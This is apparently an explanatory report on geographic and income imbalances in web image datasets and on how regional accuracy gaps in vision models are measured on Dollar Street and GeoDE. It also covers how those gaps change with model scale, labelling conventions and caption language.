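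Place names are often ambiguous. Cambridge may be in England or Massachusetts, and "Buffalo" may be a city or an animal. The team therefore matched each caption to a country in three steps. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, first picked out any place named in the caption. A program then looked up the ten closest matches in GeoNames, a large database of places. Finally, Gemini received the caption again with those matches and chose a country, or none.

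Precision is the proportion of the method's answers that are right, and recall is the proportion of the right answers that it finds. Basu and colleagues measured both on three sets of text:

| Test text | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 web captions, labelled by hand | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| About 57,000 captions with the names of towns from all over the world inserted | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| 1,665 Wikipedia sentences about ten countries with small economies | 0.95 | 0.91 |

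Matching words against a list of places had a precision of only 0.13 on the Wikipedia sentences. The new method is clearly better and does not seem to fail on little-known places, although two of the ten countries, Malta and Uruguay, are small but not poor.

A picture with "house" in its caption may be a portrait of the owner. To remove such pictures, the team trained a classifier on about 600 pictures per word that paid workers had checked. The classifier uses CLIP's embeddings, so it could reject unfamiliar-looking houses more often. The team tried to prevent this by choosing training pictures from 17 regions and four income groups, and the classifier also did well on pictures from five countries outside its training data.

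### Which countries appear

Averaged over the three collections, the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada supplied 48.0 per cent of the pictures whose captions named a place. All of Africa supplied 3.8 per cent and South America 1.8 per cent. In Re-LAION, 15 countries accounted for 77.2 per cent, and 12 of the 15 most frequent countries were the same in all three collections. The figures for Africa and South America are approximate, because the method's error rate on real captions, around 9 per cent, is larger than their combined share. However, the method found places in small economies well enough that its errors could not plausibly hide a large African share.

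The number of pictures from a country closely followed the size of its economy. The correlation with gross domestic product (GDP) was 0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation. In Re-LAION, the correlation was 0.84 for GDP but only 0.26 for population, 0.22 for GDP per person and 0.34 for the number of internet users. A country apparently needs both many people and high incomes to appear often. The weak correlation with internet users also suggests that getting more people online will not be enough to close the gap.

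Houses were the main exception, with a correlation of just 0.28. Europe supplied 61 per cent of them. One sample caption advertises a detached house for sale in Rochester. British property websites may explain much of the European share, though Basu and colleagues did not test this.

Nayeem and Rafiei made a separate count using captions on all subjects from five collections, including DataComp and CC12M. They matched the captions against a fixed list of countries, nationalities, capitals and selected cities. The US share ranged from 10 per cent in CC12M to 21 per cent in captions from the discussion site Reddit. These figures are not directly comparable with those of Basu and colleagues, partly because a short list of cities would miss a caption such as "a house in Rochester". Iceland ranked first in CC12M, with 10.2 per cent, which is so odd for a country of about 400,000 people that the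 matching rules may be at fault. Even so, the average correlation with GDP was 0.78, close to the earlier result, so the link with wealth seems to hold under both methods even though the exact shares differ.

Changing the language of the captions changes which places appear. Basu and colleagues translated captions in four other languages from the Re-LAION family into English and applied the same method. The table gives each continent's percentage of the pictures whose captions name a place:

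| Continent | English | Spanish | Greek | Japanese | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 42.8 | 18.0 | 20.2 | 14.7 | 2.8 |
| South America | 1.6 | 26.4 | 3.6 | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| Europe | 30.8 | 40.9 | 47.4 | 10.3 | 3.0 |
| Asia | 16.7 | 11.0 | 21.6 | 70.4 | 92.6 |
| Africa | 3.7 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| Oceania | 4.4 | 1.3 | 3.4 | 1.5 | 0.3 |

South America's share is about 16 times higher in Spanish captions than in English ones. Africa's share stays below 4 per cent in all five languages, even though English is an official language in Nigeria, Kenya and many other African countries. The study did not include Swahili, Arabic, Hausa or French, so it cannot show how much captions in those languages would help. In Nayeem and Rafiei's count, the US share fell from 20.0 per cent in English Wikipedia captions to 8.5 per cent in a mix of French, German, Spanish and Japanese captions.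 The ten largest economies still supplied more than half of the total in that mix.

The Hindi figures are based on little data. The team left out any word with fewer than 1,000 captions in a language, which left only five of the 20 words in Hindi. "Wedding dress" was not among them, perhaps because a Hindi speaker would more naturally name the specific garment.

### More pictures, but not always more variety

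A thousand photos of the same fjord add less than a hundred photos of different towns. Basu and colleagues measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many truly different pictures a set contains. For a set of $N$ pictures, a program compares the CLIP embedding of each picture with every other and puts the similarities in a table. Dividing the table by $N$ and computing its eigenvalues gives $N$ numbers $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_N$ that add up to one. The score is

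$$V = \exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\right)$$

If all the pictures are identical, one eigenvalue is 1, the rest are 0, and the score is 1. If no two pictures have anything in common, every eigenvalue is $1/N$ and the score is $N$.

Re-LAION had 715 pictures of roads in Norway, with a variety score of 8.8, and 274 of roads in Mexico, with a score of 14.0. The Norwegian pictures mostly showed roads in scenic landscapes. Across countries, the correlation between the number of pictures and their variety was moderate, averaging 0.54 in Re-LAION and 0.67 in DataComp.

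A set of pictures can score high for visual variety and still give a narrow impression of a country. The Mexican pictures were more varied partly because they contained people and cars, and their captions often mentioned police and migrants. The team scored only combinations of country and object with more than 100 pictures, so the correlation leaves out the places with the fewest pictures.

### What the captions leave out

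More than half of the captions name no place: 55.1 per cent in Re-LAION, 57.6 per cent in DataComp and 58.0 per cent in CC12M. The proportion varies widely by subject. In Re-LAION, it is 13 per cent for islands and 17 per cent for hotels, but 83 per cent for kitchens and 86 per cent for wedding dresses. The count is therefore least informative about private life, where the Flickr study also found few pictures.

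Nobody knows whether the pictures with no place name come from the same countries in the same proportions as the located ones. Africa accounts for 3.7 per cent of the located pictures in Re-LAION, or about 1.7 per cent of all the pictures. To match its share of the world's population, about 19 per cent, Africa would have to supply roughly 31 per cent of the pictures with no place name. That is more than eight times its share of the located pictures, a difference that seems very unlikely.

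A caption may also name a different place from the one where the photo was taken. One caption in the study describes a framed American flag, which could hang on a wall anywhere. Another advertises kitchen countertops in Calgary, but the supplier might have used a stock photo from Italy. When Naggita and colleagues searched Flickr for "Chad", only 5 per cent of the geotagged photos they found came from Chad, while 55 per cent came from the United States, presumably because Chad is also a man's name. A language model can often distinguish the name from the country by reading the rest of the caption, but it cannot detect a stock photo from the text.

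Asia accounts for 30.4 per cent of the wedding-dress pictures in Re-LAION with a known location, nearly the same share as Europe. The captions do not show what the dresses look like, so the old problem with wedding pictures may persist despite this share. Some of the pictures may show white gowns from Asian shops, and the count leaves out brides whose captions mention only a sari.

### What should "representative" mean?

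Calling a place under-represented assumes a standard for how many pictures it should have. The number could be proportional to population, proportional to internet users, or equal for every region. The table compares these standards with the English captions in Re-LAION. Its population figures are approximate. Its figures for internet users are rough because they apply ITU's 2025 regional rates to whole continents, while ITU counts North Africa with the Arab States.

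| Continent | Share of located pictures | Share of population | Share of internet users | Equal share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 42.8% | 8% | 9% | 16.7% |
| South America | 1.6% | 5% | 7% | 16.7% |
| Europe | 30.8% | 9% | 11% | 16.7% |
| Asia | 16.7% | 59% | 63% | 16.7% |
| Africa | 3.7% | 19% | 9% | 16.7% |
| Oceania | 4.4% | 1% | 1% | 16.7% |

Asia has exactly one sixth of the pictures, which is an equal share, but less than a third of what its population would justify. Oceania has only about a quarter of an equal share, but this is several times its share of the population. Africa and South America have too few pictures by all three standards. South America has the smallest percentage, but Africa has fewer pictures relative to its population.

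Counting only internet users roughly halves Africa's target, because so many Africans are offline. A collection can then meet the target while leaving out the people who had the least chance to contribute. The target could instead be based on the people a system is meant to serve. A photo app for Nigeria would then need mostly Nigerian pictures, and a shortage of Swiss ones would hardly matter. Setting this target requires knowing who the users will be. All 16 resources that Nayeem and Rafiei examined mentioned an intended audience or use, but none specified it in a form that others could check.

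A fourth standard is the number of objects that exist. Basu and colleagues applied it to eight of their 20 words. If a country's share of the pictures was at least 1.5 times its share of the real objects, they called it over-represented. If its share of the pictures was less than two thirds of its share of the objects, they called it under-represented. The results for Re-LAION were:

| Object | Real-world measure | Countries with too few pictures | Countries with too many |
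|---|---|---|---|
| House | Households | 47.5% | 14.5% |
| Car | Motor vehicles per person | 47.1% | 21.1% |
| Road | Size of road network | 23.9% | 38.0% |
| Hotel | UN tourism statistics | 37.3% | 21.0% |
| Beach | Length of coastline | 39.1% | 36.9% |
| Mountain | Average elevation | 56.2% | 14.1% |
| Island | Number of islands | 4.9% | 42.9% |
| Jewellery | Jewellery exports | 14.1% | 70.8% |

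On average, 33.8 per cent of countries had too few pictures and 32.4 per cent had too many. The United States was consistently over-represented, while Cambodia, Zimbabwe and Haiti often had too few.

Of these measures, the number of households is a sensible guide to the number of houses, but average elevation is a poor guide to the number of mountains, since a small country on a plateau would outrank a large one with several mountain ranges. Vehicles per person doesn't give the number of cars until you multiply it by population, and jewellery exports don't measure how much jewellery a country's people wear. The percentages also give every country equal weight, so Tuvalu counts as much as India.

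Comparing the number of pictures of an object with how many of those objects each country has can change which countries seem to be missing. India has nearly a fifth of the world's people but only 1 or 2 per cent of its coastline, so the same number of Indian pictures might be too few for houses and more than enough for beaches. Wedding pictures would naturally be compared with the number of weddings, so countries with large, young populations would be expected to have more of them.

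Collecting pictures in proportion to population has a practical weakness when the aim is to train a model. Tuvalu has about 10,000 people, so a proportional collection of a million pictures would contain about one from Tuvalu, and no model could learn to recognise a Tuvaluan wedding from that. For recognition, a minimum number of varied pictures from each place is probably a better target than a fixed share. But when a text-to-image model is asked for "a wedding" with no country named, someone has to decide how often each kind of wedding should appear, and population is at least a defensible starting point.

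None of these standards depends on who took the photos. A developer could give Sierra Leone its full share of images by adding thousands of visitors' photos of streets and landscapes, but the collection would still show very little of people's home life there.

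## How is a gap between regions measured?

Researchers measure a regional gap as the difference in a model's accuracy between images from different parts of the world. They need this measurement because a shortage of training pictures from a place does not prove that models work badly there. Most of the difficulty is in choosing which pictures to compare and which answers to count as correct.

### The procedure

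1. Collect pictures of the same things in each place, under the same instructions. If one region's pictures mostly show kitchens and another's mostly show cars, a difference in accuracy may only reflect the subjects.
2. Fix the labels and the rule for a right answer before running the model. Under a top-1 rule, only the model's best guess counts. Under a top-5 rule, the correct label can be anywhere among its five best guesses.
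3. Score each region separately.
4. Report the accuracy of the lowest-scoring region, the gap, and the uncertainty of the gap.

Suppose a model labels 60 of 100 pictures correctly in region A and 480 of 600 in region B. Its accuracy is 60 per cent in A and 80 per cent in B, a gap of 20 points. The overall accuracy is 77 per cent, close to B's score because B supplied most of the pictures. Someone could also describe the gap as an error rate twice as high in A, or as accuracy a quarter lower, so readers need both scores and not just the difference.

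Another 100 pictures from region A would probably give a slightly different score. If $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the two accuracies and $n_A$ and $n_B$ the numbers of pictures, an approximate 95 per cent interval for the gap is

$$(p_B - p_A) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_A(1-p_A)}{n_A} + \frac{p_B(1-p_B)}{n_B}}$$

Here this gives

$$0.20 \pm 1.96\sqrt{0.0024 + 0.00027} \approx 0.20 \pm 0.10$$

The true gap is plausibly between 10 and 30 points. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from region A, which has fewer pictures. Adding 500 pictures from A would cut the margin of error to about 5 points, whereas adding 500 from B would leave it at about 10.

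The accuracy of the lowest region matters because a gap can close without accuracy improving anywhere. For example, the gap would vanish if accuracy in B fell to 60 per cent.

The formula also treats every picture as separate evidence, but photos from one home share walls, lighting and a camera. If each home supplied ten photos and the results within a home had a correlation of 0.1, the margin would grow from 10 points to about 14.

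### Dollar Street

Dollar Street began as a website that shows how families around the world live. Anna Rosling Rönnlund created it at Gapminder, a Swedish foundation that tries to correct misconceptions about global development. *The Dollar Street Dataset* (Gaviria Rojas, Diamos and colleagues, 2022) turned its photos into a machine learning dataset of 38,479 images from 404 homes in 63 countries, covering 289 topics such as stoves, toilets and toothbrushes.

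Gapminder used household surveys to decide what kinds of families to look for. Photographers then approached families directly, often with a local helper, and spent up to a day in each home working through the list of topics. To avoid paying for access, they could offer only a small gift, such as a family portrait. Gapminder also estimated how much each adult in the household consumed per month, including food the family grew for itself, and adjusted the figure for local prices. These "incomes" run from about $27 to $19,671 a month.

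Dollar Street includes homes without internet access, which seldom appear in pictures gathered from the web. Its main weakness as a test is the small number of homes, which supplied about 95 photos each on average. Gaviria Rojas and colleagues kept each family's photos together when they divided the collection into training and test sets, so that a model could not score well just because the same kitchen appeared in its training data. The number of images per country ranges from 45 for Canada to 4,704 for India, and there are none from Australia. Researchers still use the collection, for example in *STAMP* (2026), which presents a way to predict how models will perform on unfamiliar data.

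### GeoDE

Ramaswamy, Lin and colleagues (2023) paid more than 4,500 workers, recruited through the data company Appen, to take new photos of 40 kinds of object for *GeoDE*. The collection has 61,940 photos, split roughly equally among six regions: Africa, Europe, West Asia, East Asia, Southeast Asia, and Central and South America. Each object had to be well lit and unobstructed, and had to fill at least a quarter of the picture. Each photo cost $1.08, which limited the size of the collection.

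GeoDE's uniform rules make the regions easier to compare, but they exclude the dark rooms and cluttered shelves that a phone app would have to handle. Workers needed a phone and Appen's app, so the poorest homes are probably missing. Ramaswamy and colleagues also chose objects that were likely to look different in different places. The gap on GeoDE is therefore not an estimate of the gap for household objects in general.

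The definition of "stove" may have hidden some of the variety. At first, workers sent too few photos of stoves, so the team clarified that a stove meant "any cooking surface either electric, gas, induction". Anyone who followed this literally would not have photographed a charcoal or wood stove.

In the first test on GeoDE, CLIP recognised 85.8 per cent of the objects from Europe and 78.7 per cent of those from Africa. With about 10,000 photos per region, the formula above gives a margin of error of about 1 point, so chance cannot explain the 7-point gap.

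Results for single objects are less certain, because each region has only about 260 photos of each object. To see how much accuracy would vary by chance, Ramaswamy and colleagues randomly divided the photos of each object into six groups, 500 times. For 31 of the 40 objects, accuracy in the best or worst region fell outside the range that contained 95 per cent of the random results. With six regions per object, chance would produce only about 10 such cases. Under a stricter threshold that allows for testing 40 objects at once, 21 objects still qualified. CLIP recognised 95 per cent of the stoves from the Americas, for instance, but 67 per cent of those from East Asia.

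A check of this kind is even more important when comparing many countries. If a model has a true accuracy of 75 per cent in each of 63 countries and is tested on 50 pictures from each, the lowest country would score around 60 per cent and the highest nearly 90 by chance alone. Without the check, a researcher could report a gap of almost 30 points even though the model is equally accurate in every country.

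### The 2019 test of commercial services

In February 2019, a team at Facebook tested five commercial image recognition services on Dollar Street: Amazon Rekognition, Clarifai, Google Cloud Vision, IBM Watson and Microsoft Azure. *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* reports the results, along with those for a sixth system trained only on public data. Dollar Street was smaller then, with 264 homes in 54 countries. The team used 117 of its 135 topics, leaving out abstract ones such as "most loved item".

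The services had different vocabularies, so the team asked people to look at each photo and judge whether any of a service's five best guesses matched the topic. All of these raters lived in the United States. The team thought this had little effect, but had only checked informally.

Averaged over the six systems, accuracy was about 10 points lower for homes with incomes below $50 a month than for homes with incomes above $3,500. (The paper's introduction mistakenly calls this a difference in error rate, which would mean the systems did better in poor homes.) Amazon's service was about 15 points more accurate for the United States than for Somalia or Burkina Faso. The team divided the photos into ten income groups of about 2,400 photos each, but each group included only about 26 homes, so the figures are less precise than one would expect from the number of photos.

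The most quoted example is a photo of soap from a household in Nepal living on $288 a month. All six systems labelled it as food, and Azure's guesses included cheese, bread and cake. The matching photo came from a British household living on $1,890 a month. Only two systems mentioned soap there, both as "soap dispenser", while most of the others named the sink or the bathroom. The systems therefore did less well on the British photo than retellings usually imply, although naming the sink is a more useful mistake than calling soap food.

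Google's guesses for spices included "seasoning" and "spice rack" in an American home with an income of $4,559 a month, but "drink" and "plastic bottle" in a Philippine home with $262 a month. The team concluded that household objects look different and appear in different settings across countries and incomes. A toothbrush in a home without a bathroom is harder for a model to recognise if nearly all the toothbrushes in its training images were next to a sink.

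### Guessing where a picture was taken

Recognition tests need a correct label for every object. In *No Filter*, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) introduced a test called few-shot geo-localisation, which needs only the place where each picture was taken. A program fits a simple classifier to the model's embeddings of usually 5, 10 or 25 pictures from each place. The classifier then predicts where other pictures were taken.

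Let $X$ be a table with one embedding per row, and let $Y$ have a 1 in the column of the correct place and 0 elsewhere. The program finds the table of weights $W$ that minimises

$$\lVert XW - Y \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W \rVert^2$$

The second term keeps the weights small, so that the classifier does not fit the quirks of a few pictures. The solution is

$$W = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top Y$$

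Multiplying a new picture's embedding by $W$ gives a score for each place, and the place with the highest score is the guess. The model itself stays unchanged. With so few examples, the classifier can succeed only if the embeddings already separate the places to some extent.

Pouget and colleagues compared versions of SigLIP, a relative of CLIP. One was trained on web pictures with English captions, and another on pictures with captions in any language, translated into English. Given 25 examples per region, a classifier identified the correct GeoDE region for 38.9 per cent of pictures using the first version's embeddings and for 50.4 per cent using the second's. Random guessing would give about 17 per cent. The two versions recognised GeoDE's objects almost equally well, with accuracies of 91.8 and 92.8 per cent.

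The test therefore detects a difference in training data that barely affects the recognition score, but the difference may not matter to users. A model that gave every wedding the same embedding, regardless of country, would be ideal for finding weddings, even though a classifier couldn't use its embeddings to guess where they took place. Another model might separate Indian brides from American ones perfectly and still match the Indian ones with "costume". The classifier may also rely on road signs, plants or plug sockets, which reveal the location but little about how people live there.

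### Income or culture?

Rönnlund's stated purpose for Dollar Street, as *Predicting Economic Welfare with Images on Wealth* (2022) quotes it, was to show "what life looks like on different income levels", because people in other cultures are often made to seem scary or exotic. It is slightly ironic that researchers now use the collection as a test of cultural bias. It also creates a statistical problem, since region and income overlap heavily. Gustafson, Richards and colleagues (2023), in *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies*, counted the images in each combination:

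| Region | Low income | Medium income | High income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 2,141 | 1,443 | 280 |
| Asia | 1,362 | 8,673 | 1,424 |
| Europe | 0 | 1,443 | 1,455 |
| The Americas | 339 | 2,093 | 1,223 |

Suppose that, in every region, a model recognises 60 per cent of the objects in low-income homes, 75 per cent in medium-income homes and 90 per cent in high-income homes. With the income mix in the table, its accuracy would be 68 per cent for Africa and 83 per cent for Europe. A report would show a regional gap of 15 points even though the model is equally accurate in both regions at each income level.

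Comparing regions within an income level would help separate the effect of region from that of income, but the table has no poor European homes to compare with poor homes elsewhere. Greene, Josyula and colleagues (2024), in *Digital Divides in Scene Recognition*, used a statistical model to separate the two effects. They tested three neural networks on 1,193 Dollar Street photos of bathrooms, bedrooms, kitchens and living rooms. Accuracy rose with family income and with the country's score on the Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy. For a given family income, the odds of a correct top-5 answer in the least developed group of countries were about a ninth of those in the most developed group.

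Household income thus does not explain the whole gap between countries, but the rest is not necessarily cultural, because less developed countries also differ in building materials and electricity supply. Greene and colleagues found a related pattern inside the United States, using nearly 800,000 Airbnb photos of homes. The photos had no labels to check the networks' answers against, so the team measured how certain the networks were instead of how accurate. The networks were more certain about homes in counties with higher incomes and more education. Differences between national cultures cannot explain a pattern within one country, though the effects were tiny and rental listings are not typical homes.

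### Differences between the photos

Image resolution does not seem to explain why models score worse on photos of poor homes, though other differences in photo quality might. *Bridging the Digital Divide* (2023) notes that the average size and resolution of Dollar Street images are similar across locations, and Gustafson and colleagues found almost no correlation between resolution and accuracy (below 0.05).

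Other visual differences matter more. Gustafson and colleagues asked raters how each photo differed from three typical photos of the same kind of object, choosing from 16 factors such as colour, pose and texture. For each factor, they then calculated

$$\text{error ratio} = \frac{P(\text{factor} \mid \text{error}) - P(\text{factor})}{P(\text{factor})}$$

A ratio of 1 means the factor is twice as common among the model's errors as among all the photos. In photos from low-income homes, CLIP's errors were most strongly associated with texture, partly hidden objects, and darkness. Raters noted an unusual texture in 10.2 per cent of the photos from low-income homes but 2.0 per cent of those from high-income homes.

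This method is somewhat circular. The "typical" photos were those that a standard classifier had recognised most confidently, so a photo that differs from them is likely to be harder for similar classifiers. The associations also do not show that texture or darkness caused the errors.

A dark photo may be the photographer's fault, or the kitchen may have no electric light. Darkness is a flaw in a test of whether a model can recognise a Malawian stove, but it belongs in a test of whether a phone app will work in that kitchen. GeoDE suits the first test better because of its rule about lighting, and Dollar Street suits the second. Their photos differ so much that a simple classifier trained by Ramaswamy and colleagues identified which collection a photo came from 96.1 per cent of the time, although the two collections also contain different objects.

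### Is a country a culture?

Both collections record where a photo was taken but not the culture of the people who live there. Language-model researchers have debated at length whether location can stand in for culture. Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman (2025), in *Culture is Not Trivia*, reviewed 57 papers on culture and found that 36 per cent used nationality to define it. They object that borders are political, that nations are not culturally uniform, and that a fixed test cannot follow a culture as it changes. AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens*, raise similar objections to 20 tests. They point out that anthropologists study culture as something people do and dispute in particular situations, not as a list of national traits. The survey *CultureMINE* (2026) found that language is an even more common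 substitute for culture, with 72.8 per cent of papers mainly using language and 22.2 per cent geography.

The objection also applies to pictures. Most of GeoDE's African photos come from Egypt, Nigeria and South Africa, three countries with little in common. Even the label "Nigeria" covers Yoruba, Igbo and Hausa weddings, held in churches and mosques, and a couple in Lagos may marry in a white dress and a suit. A model could score well on Nigerian weddings by recognising the white dresses and missing the rest.

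A country label is even less informative when visitors took the photos. Pouget and colleagues also used XM3600, a collection with 100 pictures for each of 36 languages. When they matched its pictures with English captions, they found no significant difference between the versions of SigLIP. After looking at the pictures, they concluded that tourists had probably taken most of those from non-Western countries. Twelve of the 100 pictures from the Arab world showed cars.

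*Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (2026) replies that such substitutes are useful if readers treat them as partial views of a culture. This seems right for recognition tests, because if a service works less well in Burkina Faso than in the United States, that gap exists however we define culture. Pouget and colleagues say they mainly compare countries, regions and income groups, and that they offer no precise definition of cultural diversity. The objection applies more strongly to claims that such a score proves a model understands a culture.

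Zhou and colleagues suggest that much of this research would do better to aim for localisation, making a system work for a particular set of users. For example, a developer could test a photo app on pictures from the families who will use it. However, dividing the same pictures into smaller groups makes each group's accuracy estimate less precise. If region A's 100 pictures came equally from four communities, each would have 25, and the margin for a community with 60 per cent accuracy would be about 19 points either way.

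### What counts as a refrigerator?

Gaviria Rojas and colleagues scored Dollar Street differently from the 2019 test. They matched 96 of its topics to ImageNet's 1,000 categories and tested networks trained on ImageNet. The average top-5 accuracy was 18.0 per cent for the poorest quarter of the images and 57.4 per cent for the richest. That gap of 39 points is about four times the one in the 2019 test, although the photos came from the same project. The two tests used different systems, but the scoring probably also contributed to the larger gap. In 2019, raters could accept any suitable word, whereas these networks had to produce a particular ImageNet label. Ramaswamy and colleagues had to leave backyards and toothpaste out of one of their tests because ImageNet has no label for them.

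Dollar Street's labels also cause trouble because they often describe what a family uses an object for. A photo of a pot may be labeled "refrigerator" if the family keeps food cool in it, and a photo of a hand may be labeled "toothbrush" if people clean their teeth with their fingers. A classifier that answers "pot" or "hand" is then marked wrong for a correct description. Such substitutes are probably more common in poor homes, which would make the income gap look larger than it is.

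Raters working for Gustafson and colleagues disagreed with the labels of 2,476 photos, or 18.1 per cent of those they checked. The team then showed the disputed photos to raters in several countries. Raters from the region where a photo was taken rejected the label 49.1 per cent of the time, and raters from elsewhere rejected it 46.8 per cent of the time, so unfamiliarity with the region was not the main reason for the disagreement. For refrigerators, 83.5 per cent of the raters in this second round rejected the label.

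### Labelling objects by their use

Removing every disputed photo would make the test tidier but exclude many of the things that poor families own. *Culture Affordance Atlas* (Nwatu, Bai and colleagues, December 2025) kept the photos and changed the question from what an object is to what people use it for. An affordance is an action that an object makes possible. A bed, a Nepali charpai and a straw mat in Malawi look very different, but people sleep on all three.

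The team used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to briefly describe what each of 270 Dollar Street topics is used for, such as an object "that provides a place to sleep". Three people from each of seven countries compared a sample of the descriptions with photos and accepted 90 per cent on average. Other AI models named the actual object in each photo, and the team corrected 1,458 of these names by hand. The resulting atlas connects 288 objects with 46 uses. At least one published source, usually an ethnographic study, supports each connection.

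On average, the identified object did not match the Dollar Street topic in 38.25 per cent of cases. This figure is rough because a language model also judged the mismatches, and the people in the seven countries checked only the descriptions of use.

Nwatu and colleagues then tested whether the descriptions changed the income gap. For each topic, CLIP ranked all the photos by how well they matched a text. If Dollar Street had 300 photos for a topic, the top 300 in the ranking counted as found, and recall was the share of the topic's photos among them. When the text described the object's use instead of naming it, the difference in recall between richer and poorer homes shrank by a median of 6 percentage points with CLIP and 11 with SigLIP 2, a newer model.

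However, overall recall fell, so part of the smaller gap may reflect worse results for richer homes. CLIP tends to respond to individual nouns, and describing a dishwasher as an object that cleans dishes also brought up photos of plates and cutlery. Combining the name and the use in one text worked better, markedly improving recall for poorer homes and reducing it only slightly for richer ones.

As in Menon and Vondrick's test with weddings, changing only the words changed the results, so the wording must have caused some of the original gap. Whether the new wording is fairer depends on what users want. Someone searching a family album for the place where food was kept cold would want the clay pot, but someone looking for a second-hand refrigerator would not.

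Better descriptions also cannot help with objects that a collection has no label for. The team searched the label lists of seven widely used collections for the 100 rarest objects in the atlas, such as the calabash, a hollowed gourd. GeoDE's list contained none of them, ImageNet's contained eight, and 34 of the objects were missing from all seven lists.

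## Do larger models and datasets close the gap?

As vision models have become much better in general, regional gaps have shrunk somewhat on GeoDE, where recent models name about nine in ten objects or more in every region. On Dollar Street, the gap between the richest and poorest homes has stayed near 30 points despite large increases in model size and training data. Changing the language of the captions reduced this gap more than those increases did.

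### Progress on ImageNet up to 2023

For years, ImageNet was the standard measure of progress in image recognition. In *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?*, Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues (2023) asked whether gains on ImageNet carried over to recognizing household objects around the world. They tested 98 models, from networks trained only on ImageNet to CLIP models trained on 2 billion captioned pictures. For each test, they plotted the models' accuracy against their ImageNet accuracy and fitted a straight line. The slope shows how many points the test score rises for each extra point on ImageNet.

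The slope for Dollar Street was 0.53. It was 1.18 for ImageNet-V2, a newer set of photos in the same style, and averaged 1.44 for three harder tests that use sketches, artwork, and objects in unusual positions. Scores on these standard tests therefore improved 2.2 to 2.8 times as fast as scores on Dollar Street (the paper's headline figure is 2.5). Part of this difference comes from the tests themselves. Scores on the sketches and artwork rose by more than 60 points, so the weakest models must have started very low there. Dollar Street's disputed labels probably also lower the scores of good models.

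Models generally did best on photos from Europe and worst on photos from Africa. For ResNets, an older standard design, the gap between the two averaged 14.5 points on Dollar Street and 5.0 on GeoDE. For the best CLIP model, it was 17.0 points on Dollar Street and 6.5 on GeoDE. Richards and colleagues also reported the figure people tend to quote, that the Dollar Street gap more than tripled from the weakest to the best of the 98 models.

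That comparison is less alarming than it seems, because the gap in percentage points can grow even when accuracy improves everywhere and the ratio between regions stays the same. For example, a model that recognises 10 per cent of the objects in European homes and 5 per cent in African ones has a gap of 5 points, while one that recognises 36 and 18 per cent has a gap of 18 points. In the study, accuracy on Dollar Street rose almost twice as fast for Europe as for Africa, which would fit this pattern. On GeoDE, accuracy improved at similar rates in the two regions.

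*STAMP* measures the accuracy gap between high-income and low-income homes on Dollar Street, both in points and in relative terms, for 27 models trained on ImageNet. It also gives each model a score that predicts how well the model will handle unfamiliar pictures. Models with higher scores had larger gaps in points (a rank correlation of 0.75). Their relative gaps tended to be smaller, but that correlation (−0.38) just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance with so few models. Better designs have thus added more points of accuracy for richer households, but they have not clearly widened the relative gap and may have narrowed it slightly.

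Neither more training data nor more parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) reduced the gaps that Richards and colleagues measured, though their estimates were too uncertain to show a trend. DINOv2, a mid-sized model with 86 million parameters trained on automatically curated data, had the smallest gap on GeoDE, at 2.5 points.

The team also tried a cheap intervention. The last layer of a network converts the features it has detected into a score for each label. Richards and colleagues retrained only this layer of one ImageNet model, using Dollar Street photos:

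| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Regional gap before | Regional gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar Street | 23.5% | 76.8% | 17.1 points | 5.5 points |
| GeoDE | 65.4% | 77.0% | 4.9 points | 1.6 points |

Some of the large gain on Dollar Street must come from learning that collection's labelling conventions, such as calling a clay pot a refrigerator. This cannot explain the improvement on GeoDE, whose photos were not used in the retraining. Before retraining, the network apparently already detected many of the right features but matched them to the wrong labels, much as CLIP did with kimonos and weddings.

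### English captions and everyone else's

Many developers of vision-language models have kept only images with English captions in their training data. To find out what is lost by doing this, Pouget and colleagues trained the same SigLIP model on three versions of a web collection: English captions only, captions in all languages, and captions in all languages with the non-English ones machine-translated into English. Each model trained on 10 billion image-caption pairs, so all had equal computing power, and they trained three copies of each to account for random variation between runs.

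| Accuracy (%) | English only | All languages | All languages, translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks in 84 countries | 43.8 | 46.2 | 49.5 |
| Dollar Street objects | 48.5 | 48.8 | 50.0 |
| GeoDE objects | 91.8 | 92.0 | 92.8 |
| MaRVL concepts | 68.3 | 69.1 | 70.0 |
| ImageNet objects | 70.4 | 66.8 | 68.2 |
| COCO, finding the caption for a picture | 59.3 | 55.8 | 54.0 |

The amount of training was fixed, so each extra photo from a place such as São Paulo replaced one with an English caption. Scores rose on landmarks, household objects and the MaRVL test, but fell on ImageNet and COCO. Native speakers of Indonesian, Mandarin, Swahili, Tamil and Turkish chose MaRVL's concepts and pictures, while ImageNet and COCO consist mainly of Western pictures. A developer who checked only ImageNet and COCO would conclude that English captions were better.

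The models in the last two columns were trained on the same pictures and differ only in the text. Translation added 3.3 points on landmarks, perhaps because the test uses English names. A model trained on pictures of Tehran's Milad Tower labeled only with its Persian name may recognize the building but fail to match it to the English label.

The model trained on English captions mistook the Milad Tower for the CN Tower in Toronto, and the cathedral in São Paulo for the Notre-Dame Basilica in Montreal. In both cases it chose a similar kind of building on another continent. The test offers 884 landmarks to choose from, and when a model has rarely seen the correct one, a famous lookalike is the natural best match.

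On Dollar Street, the English-only model recognised 29.9 per cent of the objects in homes with incomes below about $200 a month and 62.4 per cent in homes above about $2,000. With translated captions from all languages, the gap fell from 32.5 points to 27.4. Average accuracy also rose, so the gap did not narrow merely because results for richer homes got worse. Results fell somewhat for North America and Europe and rose for Africa and South America.

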